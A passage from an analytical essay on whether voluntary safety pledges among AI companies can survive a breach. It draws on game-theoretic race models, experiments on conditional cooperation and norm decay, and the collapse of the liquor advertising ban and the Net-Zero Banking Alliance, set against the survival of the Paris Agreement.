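| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's ability is public, the leading team can take precautions if it has a large lead but cuts them if a rival is close behind. Making all abilities public is usually less safe than letting each team know only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

This is compatible with the case for exposing breaches, because the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues analyse the effect of knowing how capable rivals are, whereas the five companies need to know whether their rivals are complying. One document may reveal both, as when a report on a model's dangerous abilities shows competitors that the company ran the tests it promised and how far ahead it is. Publishing whether the tests took place, without every score, would presumably keep more of the benefit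 of disclosure.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about pledges to slow down. Gan models three labs that each choose what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch this stage to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is an illustration rather than an estimate.

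In Gan's model, a month of delay is worthwhile to the industry if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.0025. A racing lab needs a reduction of 0.083 to justify the same delay. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the lab's fear of losing the commercial prize, and only 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The exact split depends largely on how fast Gan assumes the labs race, but it suggests that a signatory may abandon its precautions mainly to protect its market position, even if it gives full weight to the shared danger.

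Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt a common pace would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses one constant pace for the whole race and cannot punish a rival later. This resembles a single period of the five-company example, in which a company always gains by breaking its promise. The result is a good reason not to trust a pledge when rivals cannot monitor compliance or respond to a breach, but it does not rule out that a pledge could hold when they can do both.

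Rivals don't always copy each other in Gan's model. If one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is large relative to what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up when the prize is relatively small. In the baseline case, they don't react to a small change. The same should hold in reverse, so a lab that breaches a pledge by speeding up a little won't necessarily lead its rivals to speed up too.

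### Races in which rivals can react

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can punish each other. Each continuously chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

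At low levels of risk, companies that start out equal cannot sustain permanent restraint. At high levels, pacing (keeping development in step with safety research) is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do, much as in the assurance game. In one example from this middle range, two equal companies that start level with safety research would earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

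In the middle range of risk, a grim trigger can support pacing. Both companies hold back until either departs from the agreed path, then race forever. But if a company can develop a model internally for some time before its rival sees it, it can build a lead that later retaliation won't remove. When the risk never rises above a certain ceiling, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. At high levels of risk the lag doesn't matter, because each company is better off holding back even without a threat. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where companies would hold back only because they fear retaliation.

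*Racing to Ruin* complicates the case for transparency. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a delay, and fears that the rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means a company loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both companies wait for this, neither stops.

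In one example, a company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and continuing the race would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average. When news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, both companies stopping at once is one possible equilibrium. With delays between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With shorter delays, stopping becomes worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse if trust is low. However, the example assumes that a decision to stop is irreversible, whereas a company that has only kept up its safety tests can drop them as soon as it discovers that a rival has done so.

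### A model of pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest model to a safety pledge. Companies meet in pairs and copy strategies that earn more. In the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but a company that wins the race this way may lose everything in a disaster. When the chance of such a disaster is between 33% and 78%, safe development is better for the companies collectively, but without enforcement unsafe development spreads.

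Before two companies race to develop AI, either can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a company that complies can then slow down a rival that cheats. Some companies sign and comply, and some of these also accept a loss to punish cheats. Others sign and cheat, or openly refuse to sign.

When punishment slows cheats a lot and the punisher only a little, developers that sign, comply and punish cheats become the most common group in the lower part of the range where safety needs enforcement. They develop safely with partners that have signed but unsafely with those that refuse, so refusing to sign offers no easy advantage. If punishment slows both sides equally, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution has similar results.

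This result is encouraging for pledges that companies can enforce, but it offers little support for the White House and Seoul pledges, which gave signatories no way to punish a breach. An AI developer has few lawful ways to slow a rival directly. It can criticise the rival, or drop its own precautions, which endangers everyone. The model also treats a disaster as a loss to the company that took the risk. If the public or other developers would suffer too, society could have reason to want restraint at risks far below 33%.

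### Where the assumptions fit AI developers badly

Most of these models have two players, or several identical ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to build very powerful AI, lists its symmetric two-player race first among its limitations. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race among more than two companies, with the same payoffs per round as Han and colleagues' main example. This removes only part of the problem, because real developers also differ in money, technical lead and how much they would lose in an accident.

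In the five-company example, a company whose own compliance is worth more than 3 to it will comply even if all the others stop, as Lenox suggested Dow and DuPont might have done in chemicals. A company that is falling behind may gain much more from a breach. If it would win customers worth another 4 before the others reacted, it would earn 8 instead of 4, and δ would have to be at least 3/4 for it to keep complying. An average δ for the industry can therefore be misleading, because the company with the weakest reason to comply is the most likely to breach first.

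New labs also enter the field. They have no record by which others can judge them, and they may not sign the pledge. In Gan's baseline, adding a fourth lab raises the share of computing that each lab devotes to capability research from 50% to the maximum of 95%. Even if all the original signatories remain trustworthy, keeping their agreement may no longer be worthwhile.

Companies have less incentive to comply for the sake of future gains when the race could end. If everyone knew which period would be the last, nobody would have a reason to comply in it. Nobody would then have a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end is less damaging. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. This corresponds to a δ of 0.8, which is high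 enough for four of the five companies to keep complying if they spot a breach immediately, but too low for all five to do so if a breach stays hidden for four periods.

Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would make repeated games a better fit. But if a company sees a 40% chance each year that a rival will gain an unbeatable lead, its annual discount factor δ cannot exceed 0.6. Its reasons to keep a promise would weaken as such a lead became more imminent. But its AI systems would probably also be more dangerous by then, which favours restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies fear a disaster more than losing the race.

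Finally, most models in which companies can punish a breach assume that everyone can recognise one. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and Askell and colleagues note that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was of this kind. Suppose one of the five companies does something similar, and two others call it a breach and stop complying in protest. The remaining two, who saw nothing wrong, now earn 0 at best by complying and have seen what look to them like two unprovoked breaches. They will probably stop complying too, even if the first company had kept its word.

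## What experiments show about people who see others break a rule

The companies in these models react to a breach because it changes their expected profits. People in experiments often react even when they gain nothing by it, because many will contribute to a common good only as long as others do. Economists call this conditional cooperation. If the people who run AI companies behave this way, a breach could weaken a pledge even when it doesn't affect the other companies' profits.

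### Why contributions decline

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested 44 students in Zurich in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each group member, including the contributor, so contributing a token cost the student 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6.

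Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and set that person's contribution from their table, so any entry could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity. Half of them gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, gave nothing whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further. The remaining three followed other patterns.

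Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched what the others gave exactly. Most tended to give less, and only 11.9% of the entries in the group's tables were higher than the others' contributions. A later study in Russia found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types, according to FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, which tracks replications.

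A single free rider can greatly reduce how much people like this contribute. Suppose four people always give the group's average from the previous round, and a fifth always gives nothing. If the four start by giving 100 each, the average is 80, so they each give 80 in the next round. The average then falls to 64, and to about 51 the round after. Without the fifth person, the four would keep giving 100 each.

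But contributions can also fall without a free rider. If all five people feel entitled to do slightly less than the others, and each gives 90% of the last average, contributions will still fall, though more slowly.

| Round | Each of four gives, if they match the average and a fifth gives nothing | Each of five gives, if all give 90% of the average | Each of four gives, if they give 90% of the average and a fifth gives nothing |
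|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| 3 | 64 | 81 | 52 |
| 4 | 51 | 73 | 37 |

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) investigated which of these causes matters more. Their 140 students filled in the same kind of table and played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Each time, they guessed what the others would give. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell over time in all six sessions.

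Students' guesses were roughly a weighted average of their previous guesses and the contributions they had just seen, so their expectations fell only because contributions did. In a simulation where players formed expectations this way and contributed exactly what they expected others to, contributions stayed at about 8. When the simulated players instead followed the students' own tables, contributions declined much as they had in the laboratory.

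Fischbacher and Gächter then replaced everyone with identical players, none of them free riders, who gave 0.956 tokens plus 42.5% of what they expected from the others. If such players expect the others to give what they gave in the previous round, their contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 and then 2.8, and level off at about 1.7. In the experiment, free riders sped up the decline and probably explain why it continued in the last few rounds, but most of the decline would have happened without them.

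A pledge could therefore decay even if no single company could be called the defector. But Fischbacher and Gächter cite an earlier experiment by James Andreoni in which people began to cooperate again when the game restarted, so a new summit or a renewed pledge might help reverse the decay even if nobody's incentives had changed.

### When people see a rule broken

Norm decay is a fall in compliance that occurs because people come to think that others no longer comply or no longer disapprove of breaches. People can hold one of these beliefs without the other. For example, they may know that littering is common but also that most people dislike it.

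*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008), the best-known study of norm decay, tested whether passers-by in the Dutch city of Groningen would break one rule after seeing signs, arranged by the researchers in public places, that another had been broken. In one experiment, the researchers left flyers on bicycles parked in an alley with no bins. A third of the cyclists dropped the flyer or hung it on another bicycle when the alley walls were clean, and more than two-thirds did so when the walls were covered in graffiti.

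| What people saw or heard | What they could then do | Share who did it without the disorder | Share with it | People observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti next to a sign forbidding it | Litter | 33% | 69% | 154 |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Ignore a "no entry" sign | 27% | 82% | 93 |
| Shopping trolleys that nobody had returned | Litter | 30% | 58% | 120 |
| Illegal fireworks | Litter | 52% | 80% | 96 |
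| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% | 131 |
| Litter around a mailbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% | 143 |

Keizer and colleagues think that seeing someone break a rule makes people care less about behaving properly in general, so laziness and greed influence them more. If so, a company that saw a rival miss a reporting deadline might become more careless about something unrelated, such as the security of its model weights.

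However, these effects are suspiciously large, and *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticises how the researchers obtained them. The theft results are especially fragile. Both comparisons use the same 71 people who passed a clean mailbox, about nine of whom stole the envelope. For the littered mailbox, Keizer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, but the usual chi-squared test on their figures gives about 0.06, just short of statistical significance.

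Larger studies found that disorder had less effect than originally thought. Volker (2017) reached this conclusion after repeating and extending the experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Lanfear's *Disorder in the Neighborhood* describes a version in six Seattle neighbourhoods, in which a lost letter containing $5 lay near a mailbox. Of roughly 3,500 passers-by, 1.6% stole the letter whether or not there was graffiti or litter around. Disorder did make people less helpful, with 7.6% posting the letter when the area was messy and 10.4% when it was tidy. Visible disorder may well encourage some bad behaviour, but it would be rash to assume that one kind of breach leads to more serious ones.

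### Whose example people follow

Unlike someone who sees anonymous graffiti, an AI developer usually knows which rival broke a promise. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009), 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University had five minutes to solve 20 problems, too little time for anyone to finish. In some sessions an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with the full payment. Nine of 37 people also claimed a perfect score when he wore a plain T-shirt and so seemed to be a fellow student, compared with 1 of 28 when he wore the shirt of the rival University of Pittsburgh.

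This result should carry little weight by itself. The numbers were small, and Ariely and Ayal both stated in Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a page about the origin of the study's data, that they had never had the raw data and that none was available to reproduce the results. Ayal pointed to other experiments with similar findings.

Better evidence comes from *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022), in which 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania could give money to a charity or take money from it. In each of 20 rounds, the student and the charity both started with 100 units, worth $10. Separate surveys showed that students considered taking the money inappropriate, but between 42% and 45% of participants took some in the first round.

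Students who never learned what others did took on average only 4.9 units more in later rounds than in the first, while those who saw the choices of one or three other students took 21.9 units more. For each unit that the others had taken on average, a student gave about 0.24 units less in the next round, but seeing others give had no measurable effect. The students could not affect one another's earnings, so they were not retaliating or protecting themselves against exploitation.

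A trivial sign of similarity prevented much of this decline. Bicchieri and colleagues told some of the students whether the others in their group had known when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. These students took only 7.5 units more than in the first round. They still copied bad examples, though about half as strongly, and they now copied good ones too. The researchers concede that they would have needed a further test with meaningless labels to be sure similarity was responsible.

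Gino and colleagues found that people were more likely to copy a cheat who belonged to their own group, whereas people in the Philadelphia study seem to have been less influenced by bad examples from people similar to them. The studies differ in too many ways to settle which result is more general, but in both, people's responses depended on who set the example.

*Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, an earlier version of the Philadelphia study, traced the decline to changes in people's beliefs about the norm. These changes had a major effect on people who had obeyed the norm at first, so the decline did not come only from careless people getting worse.

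People react differently to others' dishonesty. Böhm, Goerg and Wasserka-Zhurakhovska (2023), in *How Does Unethical Behavior Spread?*, recruited 1,351 people online and told some of them how dishonest others had been in a different game. Women cheated more when they heard of more dishonesty. Men did not, but they cheated more when merely asked to guess how dishonest others had been.

### Whether it is better not to know

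If seeing others break a rule leads people to break it too, exposing more breaches could do harm. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that norms survive partly because most breaches stay unknown, which he called the "preventive effect of ignorance". People who believe that nearly everyone complies have a reason to comply too, and would lose it if they learned how many don't. On this view, an audit showing that AI developers kept only about half of their commitments might encourage developers with better records to do less.

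Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, tested whether news of other people's breaches encourages cheating, using 466 participants. Such news might encourage someone to cheat because it suggests that cheats get away with it, or because the person only wants to comply if others do. To isolate the second reason, the researchers had people roll a die in private, so that nobody could be punished for lying, and paid them according to the number they reported.

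*Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013), a follow-up with 240 people, was published before the original experiment. It also asked people what they believed about others before telling them what others had reported. Each person reported twelve rolls in each of four paid rounds. People lied slightly more on average when given this information, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rauhut notes that the earlier experiment found a stronger effect in the same direction.

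The small average effect combined large effects in opposite directions. Among people who had underestimated how much others lied, an estimated 25.6% lied if they received the news and 12.7% if they did not. Among those who had overestimated it, the news reduced the share of liars from 56.3% to 21.8%. At least 70% of people underestimated lying at first.

These figures probably make the two opposite effects of the news look clearer than they were. Rauhut could not assign beliefs at random, and he regrouped people by belief each round, so the news could move someone from one group to the other. Still, it makes sense that the effect of the news depends on what people suspected beforehand. A developer that assumed its rivals were running all their promised tests would be discouraged to learn that they ran only half, but one that assumed they ran none might be reassured.

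People can't punish a breach they don't know about, which is the obvious objection to Popitz. Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that people punish free riders even at their own expense, and more heavily the less the free riders contribute. The dice experiments deliberately excluded punishment, so they could measure the harm done by exposure but not the benefit of making punishment possible. Rauhut himself observes that revelations often lead to harsher penalties and stronger support for the norm, as with child abuse by Catholic priests. Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive to companies that care only about profit, as the five-company example showed.

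Popitz's argument is therefore most worrying when breaches become public and go unpunished, because everyone then learns that others are cheating and getting away with it. A pledge without penalties carries this risk every time someone publishes a list of who has failed to comply.

### From people to companies

None of these experiments involved companies. In the experiments, a student decides alone, within minutes, about a few dollars. At an AI developer, a decision to drop an expensive safety test may involve lawyers, executives and the board, and could affect billions of dollars of investors' money. A manager who would give up $10 to be fair may not feel free to give up a product launch. We therefore can't infer from these results that about half of AI developers are conditional cooperators. With this much money at stake, the incentives in the earlier models probably matter more than they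 do in a laboratory.

Fischbacher and Gächter also took care to stop participants from recognising or influencing one another. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, know each other, can talk directly and will meet again, which should make it easier to clear up misunderstandings and to shame a defector. Small numbers alone may not help much, since Bicchieri and colleagues found no difference between groups of two and groups of four. Knowing each other also doesn't guarantee fellow feeling. Executives who regard a rival as reckless may see its breach as typical of that company and draw no lesson from it about their own behaviour.

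People's habit of doing slightly less than others seems to me the finding most likely to apply to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on emotion.

A company's lawyers may advise it to do what the rest of the industry does, since a common practice is easier to defend. Executives may ask why a test should take six weeks when a competitor finishes the same test in four. If every company then interprets its obligations a little loosely, standards will fall as they do in the table's 90% column. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room a framework can leave for loose interpretation. Written thresholds do not slip by 10% a year, so the decline would probably start with things that outsiders can't easily see, such as how long testers get or how hard they try.

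Norm decay could also reach companies through their staff. Engineers and managers run the tests, guard the model weights and decide whether a worrying result deserves another week's work. Many presumably hear what happens at rival companies from friends or former colleagues there. If they react as the students in Philadelphia did, they will pay more attention to a rival's lapses than to its diligence, unless they feel they belong to the same profession as the rival's staff. But employees, unlike the students, can object, resign or go to the press.

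Böhm and colleagues mention Enron, Wirecard and Volkswagen as companies where misconduct was widespread at every level. These cases make it plausible that bad behaviour spreads within a company, but they do not show it spreading from one company to another.

There is much less reason to expect a breach of one promise to weaken unrelated ones. The evidence from Groningen was already weak, and in a large company the people who publish reports are usually not the people who protect model weights. A breach would have to change senior management's attitude before it affected both groups.

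The timing and pattern of later breaches could help show whether norms or lost profits caused them. If developers respond only to lost profits, a breach should mainly affect the defector's closest competitors. If the breach also changes what staff and managers consider normal, standards should slip even at companies that lose no customers to the defector.

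## Other voluntary agreements after a member openly broke or left them

Prominent members have openly broken or left several voluntary agreements outside AI. American distillers dropped a decades-old advertising ban within months of one company's breach, and a climate alliance of banks closed ten months after its largest American members began to leave. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, but no wave of withdrawals followed. The order of events helps to show whether later defectors were following the first or reacting to something that affected all members.

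### Seagram and the ban on liquor advertising

American distillers voluntarily kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. According to Thomas Hemphill's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* for the Cato Institute (1998), they adopted the ban to placate people who were angry about the end of Prohibition. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and never adopted one.

By the 1990s distillers were losing market share, mostly to beer. Sales of spirits in the United States fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% to 29%, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. In autumn 1995, executives at the major distiller Seagram wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to abandon the industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. They cited other products, including Canon cameras, that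 had increased sales and taken customers from competitors by advertising on television. They decided to start with cable channels and local stations, and to make no announcement.

Seagram first aired a whiskey commercial in March 1996, during an equestrian event on cable, and then in June on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). President Clinton said he was disappointed and urged the company to return to the ban. Seagram instead added more stations and a second whiskey, Chivas Regal, whose sales had been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. By the autumn, two more distillers, Paddington and Sidney Frank, were also moving towards broadcast advertising.

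The Distilled Spirits Council, the industry's trade association, did not condemn the breach. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* reported that the council's president insisted the industry had a right to advertise on television. On 7 November 1996, five months after the Texas commercial, the council's policy board voted unanimously to drop the ban, which had covered television for 48 years. The board's eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country.

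The Los Angeles Times (1998) credited Seagram with prompting the other distillers to end their voluntary advertising ban, and the timing seems to fit. But they can hardly have lost many customers by November to commercials on a few local stations. They must have acted because they expected to lose customers later, or because they already wanted to end the ban. Hemphill gives reasons to believe the second explanation. Distillers had resented the ban for years, and in May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, which made it much less likely that Congress could replace the voluntary ban with a law. Britain's distillers ended a similar voluntary ban the same year. Seagram may therefore have mattered mainly because it went first and showed the others that they could survive the political anger.

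The anger itself did not restore the ban. The Federal Communications Commission split two to two in July 1997 on whether to investigate, and a bill to write the ban into law did not pass.

Seagram's gain is less clear. Its commercials aired, but ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor advertising and NBC advised its stations to do the same. Hemphill attributes the refusals to fear of a public outcry and of losing beer advertising, on which brewers spent $626 million in 1995. By April 1998 Seagram's commercials had reached 51 television markets and 119 radio markets. NBC agreed to take liquor advertising in December 2001 and abandoned the plan the following March, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The distillers' promise collapsed within months, but broadcasters, who had their own reasons to refuse liquor advertising, preserved part of its effect for years.

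### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Members promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to TerraDaily's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

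The first bank to leave thought the alliance was too weak. GLS, a small German green lender and founding member, left in January 2023 in protest because larger members were still financing new fossil-fuel projects in Africa, American Banker's *Wall Street's CO2 agenda drives green bank GLS to quit alliance* reported. King and Lenox had looked for this kind of departure in Responsible Care and did not find it. The main exodus began nearly two years after GLS left, but the large American banks had already shown that they could get what they wanted without leaving. In 2022 JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America threatened to leave if the alliance enforced binding limits on fossil-fuel finance, and the alliance's parent group then loosened its ties with the campaign that had proposed the limits.

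| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs announces that it is leaving |
| By 7 January 2025 | Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan have also left |
| 17 January | Four large Canadian banks announce their departure |
| March | Sumitomo Mitsui and Nomura, both Japanese, leave |
| April | The alliance drops its strict requirement to aim for 1.5°C of warming |
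| July and August | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August | The steering group calls a vote on ending membership |
| 3 October | The alliance closes after the remaining members vote for it |

The banks left openly, so the other members learned that leaving was possible and what consequences followed. Because a bank that left had withdrawn its promise to the alliance, its exit gave them no evidence about whether the remaining banks were secretly breaking theirs.

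The banks that left were much larger than average. After the first five American departures, the alliance had 142 members with combined assets of $64 trillion, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. By August 2025, it had 125 members with $41 trillion (Insurance Journal, 2025), a drop of 12% in membership and 36% in assets.

### Pressure from politicians and from other banks' exits

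American banks had a strong reason to leave whatever their competitors did. In October 2023, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began reviewing Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and others under a state law that bars public bodies from hiring companies that boycott oil and gas, so the banks stood to lose their work on Texas municipal bonds. Eighteen states led by Tennessee were also investigating whether the six largest American banks had violated antitrust or consumer protection laws. Goldman Sachs left a month after the Republicans' election victory in November 2024, when this pressure was about to increase.

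Texas quickly and publicly rewarded banks for leaving the NZBA. When Wells Fargo left, Attorney General Paxton closed his review of the bank and called on the remaining members to follow it, according to his office. He closed three more reviews once all the major American banks had left, and BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025) reported that he had dropped the threat over bond deals. The effect of political pressure is hard to separate from that of earlier exits, because Paxton used each departure to show the next bank what it could gain. Tennessee required more than leaving. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition Score Victory for Consumer Choice* (2025) explained that the state's coalition ended only the investigation of Wells Fargo, which had also abandoned its own net-zero targets.

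There is better evidence outside the United States that some exits encouraged others. The Canadian banks left six weeks after Goldman Sachs and, according to The Squamish Chief, did not cite American politics. HSBC noted in its *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) that many of its global peers had also withdrawn. Barclays said the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". European executives had valued the alliance partly for the access it gave them to other banks, so each large exit made membership less useful to the banks that remained.

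A bank worried about American lawsuits might still find the alliance's shrinking membership a more dignified reason to give for leaving. The pattern of exits suggests that politics mattered outside America too. In August 2025 the EU banks thought most likely to leave were those with a lot of American business, and people close to the alliance said these banks feared accusations of bias against oil. ING, Danske Bank, Swedbank and other northern European banks still supported the alliance, even though they had lost the same prestigious fellow members. If the shrinking membership fully explained the exits, these banks should have been just as eager to leave.

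Hartanto and colleagues studied the share prices of 102 listed banks and found that banks leaving the alliance made no significant gain on average around their announcements, although American banks tended to do better than the rest. On several exit dates, shares in banks that stayed did worse than would otherwise have been expected. They conclude that investors came to see membership as more costly as the alliance lost credibility. This is the closest available evidence to a measured loss from keeping a promise after others have abandoned it, though a political development that threatened all the remaining members on the same dates could also have contributed.

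Levy and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that banks retreated more for business reasons than political ones, because net-zero alliances never made much commercial sense. Investors seem to have agreed at first. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors took the promise seriously and expected it to be expensive. Investors did not react significantly to later signings or exits.

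Yet the promise may have had very little effect on what the banks did. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) used European credit records and found that banks with net-zero commitments neither reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted nor increased their financing of renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to cut emissions. If members hardly changed their lending after joining, they had little to reverse when they left.

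The Net-Zero Banking Alliance unravelled, but it is much harder to show that its members' conduct got worse. Fossil-fuel financing by the six largest American banks was 25% lower in the first seven months of 2025 than a year earlier, although low prices were hurting the oil industry at the time. Most of the banks that left also said they would keep their own climate goals. HSBC lost some green customers because it left, and the Church of England's pension board questioned both HSBC and Barclays about their decisions.

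### The United States and the Paris Agreement

Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each government sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and must report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing one. On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave and immediately stop carrying out its commitments. The treaty's notice rules delayed the formal exit until 4 November 2020. For more than three years, the world's second-largest emitter remained a member while openly disregarding its target. This makes the United States more like a visible defector than any of the banks.

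President Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later.

Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia stayed in the Paris Agreement, although a 2018 study had named them as likely to follow the United States out. After the second American withdrawal, the Center for American Progress counted only Iran, Libya and Yemen as other countries outside the agreement. Around the time of the first formal exit, several large economies made more ambitious promises. China pledged to reach net zero by 2060, and Japan and South Korea by 2050, according to IISD's *The U.S. Has Exited the Paris Agreement. Does it Matter?*. In July 2025 China and the European Union jointly promised to strengthen their targets, TribLive reported.

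Counting members is a crude test, however, because a discouraged government can stay in and promise less. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UN's climate secretariat found "a stagnation in aggregate NDC ambition level" in November 2024 (NDCs are the countries' targets). The second US withdrawal came later, so it cannot have caused this. The first may have contributed, but to establish that, one would need to know what governments would have promised if the United States had stayed.

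Sælen, Hovi and colleagues explored this question in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, using a computer simulation of 162 participants, counting the EU as one. Each participant starts with some willingness to cut emissions, inferred from its first target, then adjusts its target in response to what others have promised and delivered. A reciprocity setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly it adjusts. At 0.5, when others' contributions rise by one percentage point, a country becomes willing to contribute half a point more. Countries give less weight to promises from those with a poor record. The researchers based part of the model on Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

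When reciprocity is zero, the American withdrawal affects only American emissions. When reciprocity is high, the withdrawal also affects other countries' emissions. This effect is slow at first, because a target takes five to ten years to influence emissions, but it keeps growing. In an optimistic scenario, it exceeds the effect on American emissions from about 2040. Reciprocity is therefore both necessary for the agreement's success and the reason a defector can do so much harm. Even if the United States never left and no country weakened its target, only 0.64% of the simulated combinations of assumptions kept warming within 2°C. The share fell to 0.33% if the United States was absent for one presidential term and to 0.12% if it was absent for two.

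These are shares of the combinations the researchers chose to examine, not probabilities. The researchers could not measure reciprocity, and they left out the possibility that countries do more when another does less. They also assumed that the United States would come back for good after one or two terms, but it came back and left again. The model still explains how a withdrawal could do serious damage without prompting a single exit, and why it would be too early to see most of that damage now.

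One experiment suggests that reciprocity may be weak, at least among the public, which tempers the laboratory evidence on conditional cooperation. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* describes a survey of about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States that randomly varied what respondents were told about other countries' behavior. Respondents cared about other countries' contributions, but, as the title indicates, news of failures seemed unlikely to undermine their support for the agreement. Governments may be less forgiving than survey respondents, whose answers have no consequences for them.

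### Comparing the cases

| | Spirits advertising ban | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the defector a leading member? | Yes | Yes, in December 2024, though not in January 2023 | Yes |
| Was its gain plain? | It gained airtime, but its extra sales are unknown | Yes for American banks, through less legal pressure | No |
| Did others lose business by staying? | Probably not by the time of the vote, but they could expect to | Some risked public contracts, and their shares fell on several exit dates | Little sign of it |
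| Did an outside body keep the agreement alive? | No, though broadcasters kept many of the commercials off the air | No, because the UN convened it but the members could close it | Yes, a treaty with its own timetable of reports and targets |

A leading member broke or left each of these agreements, so the defector's importance cannot explain why the Paris Agreement survived. The banking alliance allows a partial comparison between small and large defectors, since few banks followed GLS, a small bank, when it left in 2023, and many followed Goldman Sachs. But the two exits differed in much more than bank size, because GLS wanted stricter rules and Goldman Sachs left under political attack.

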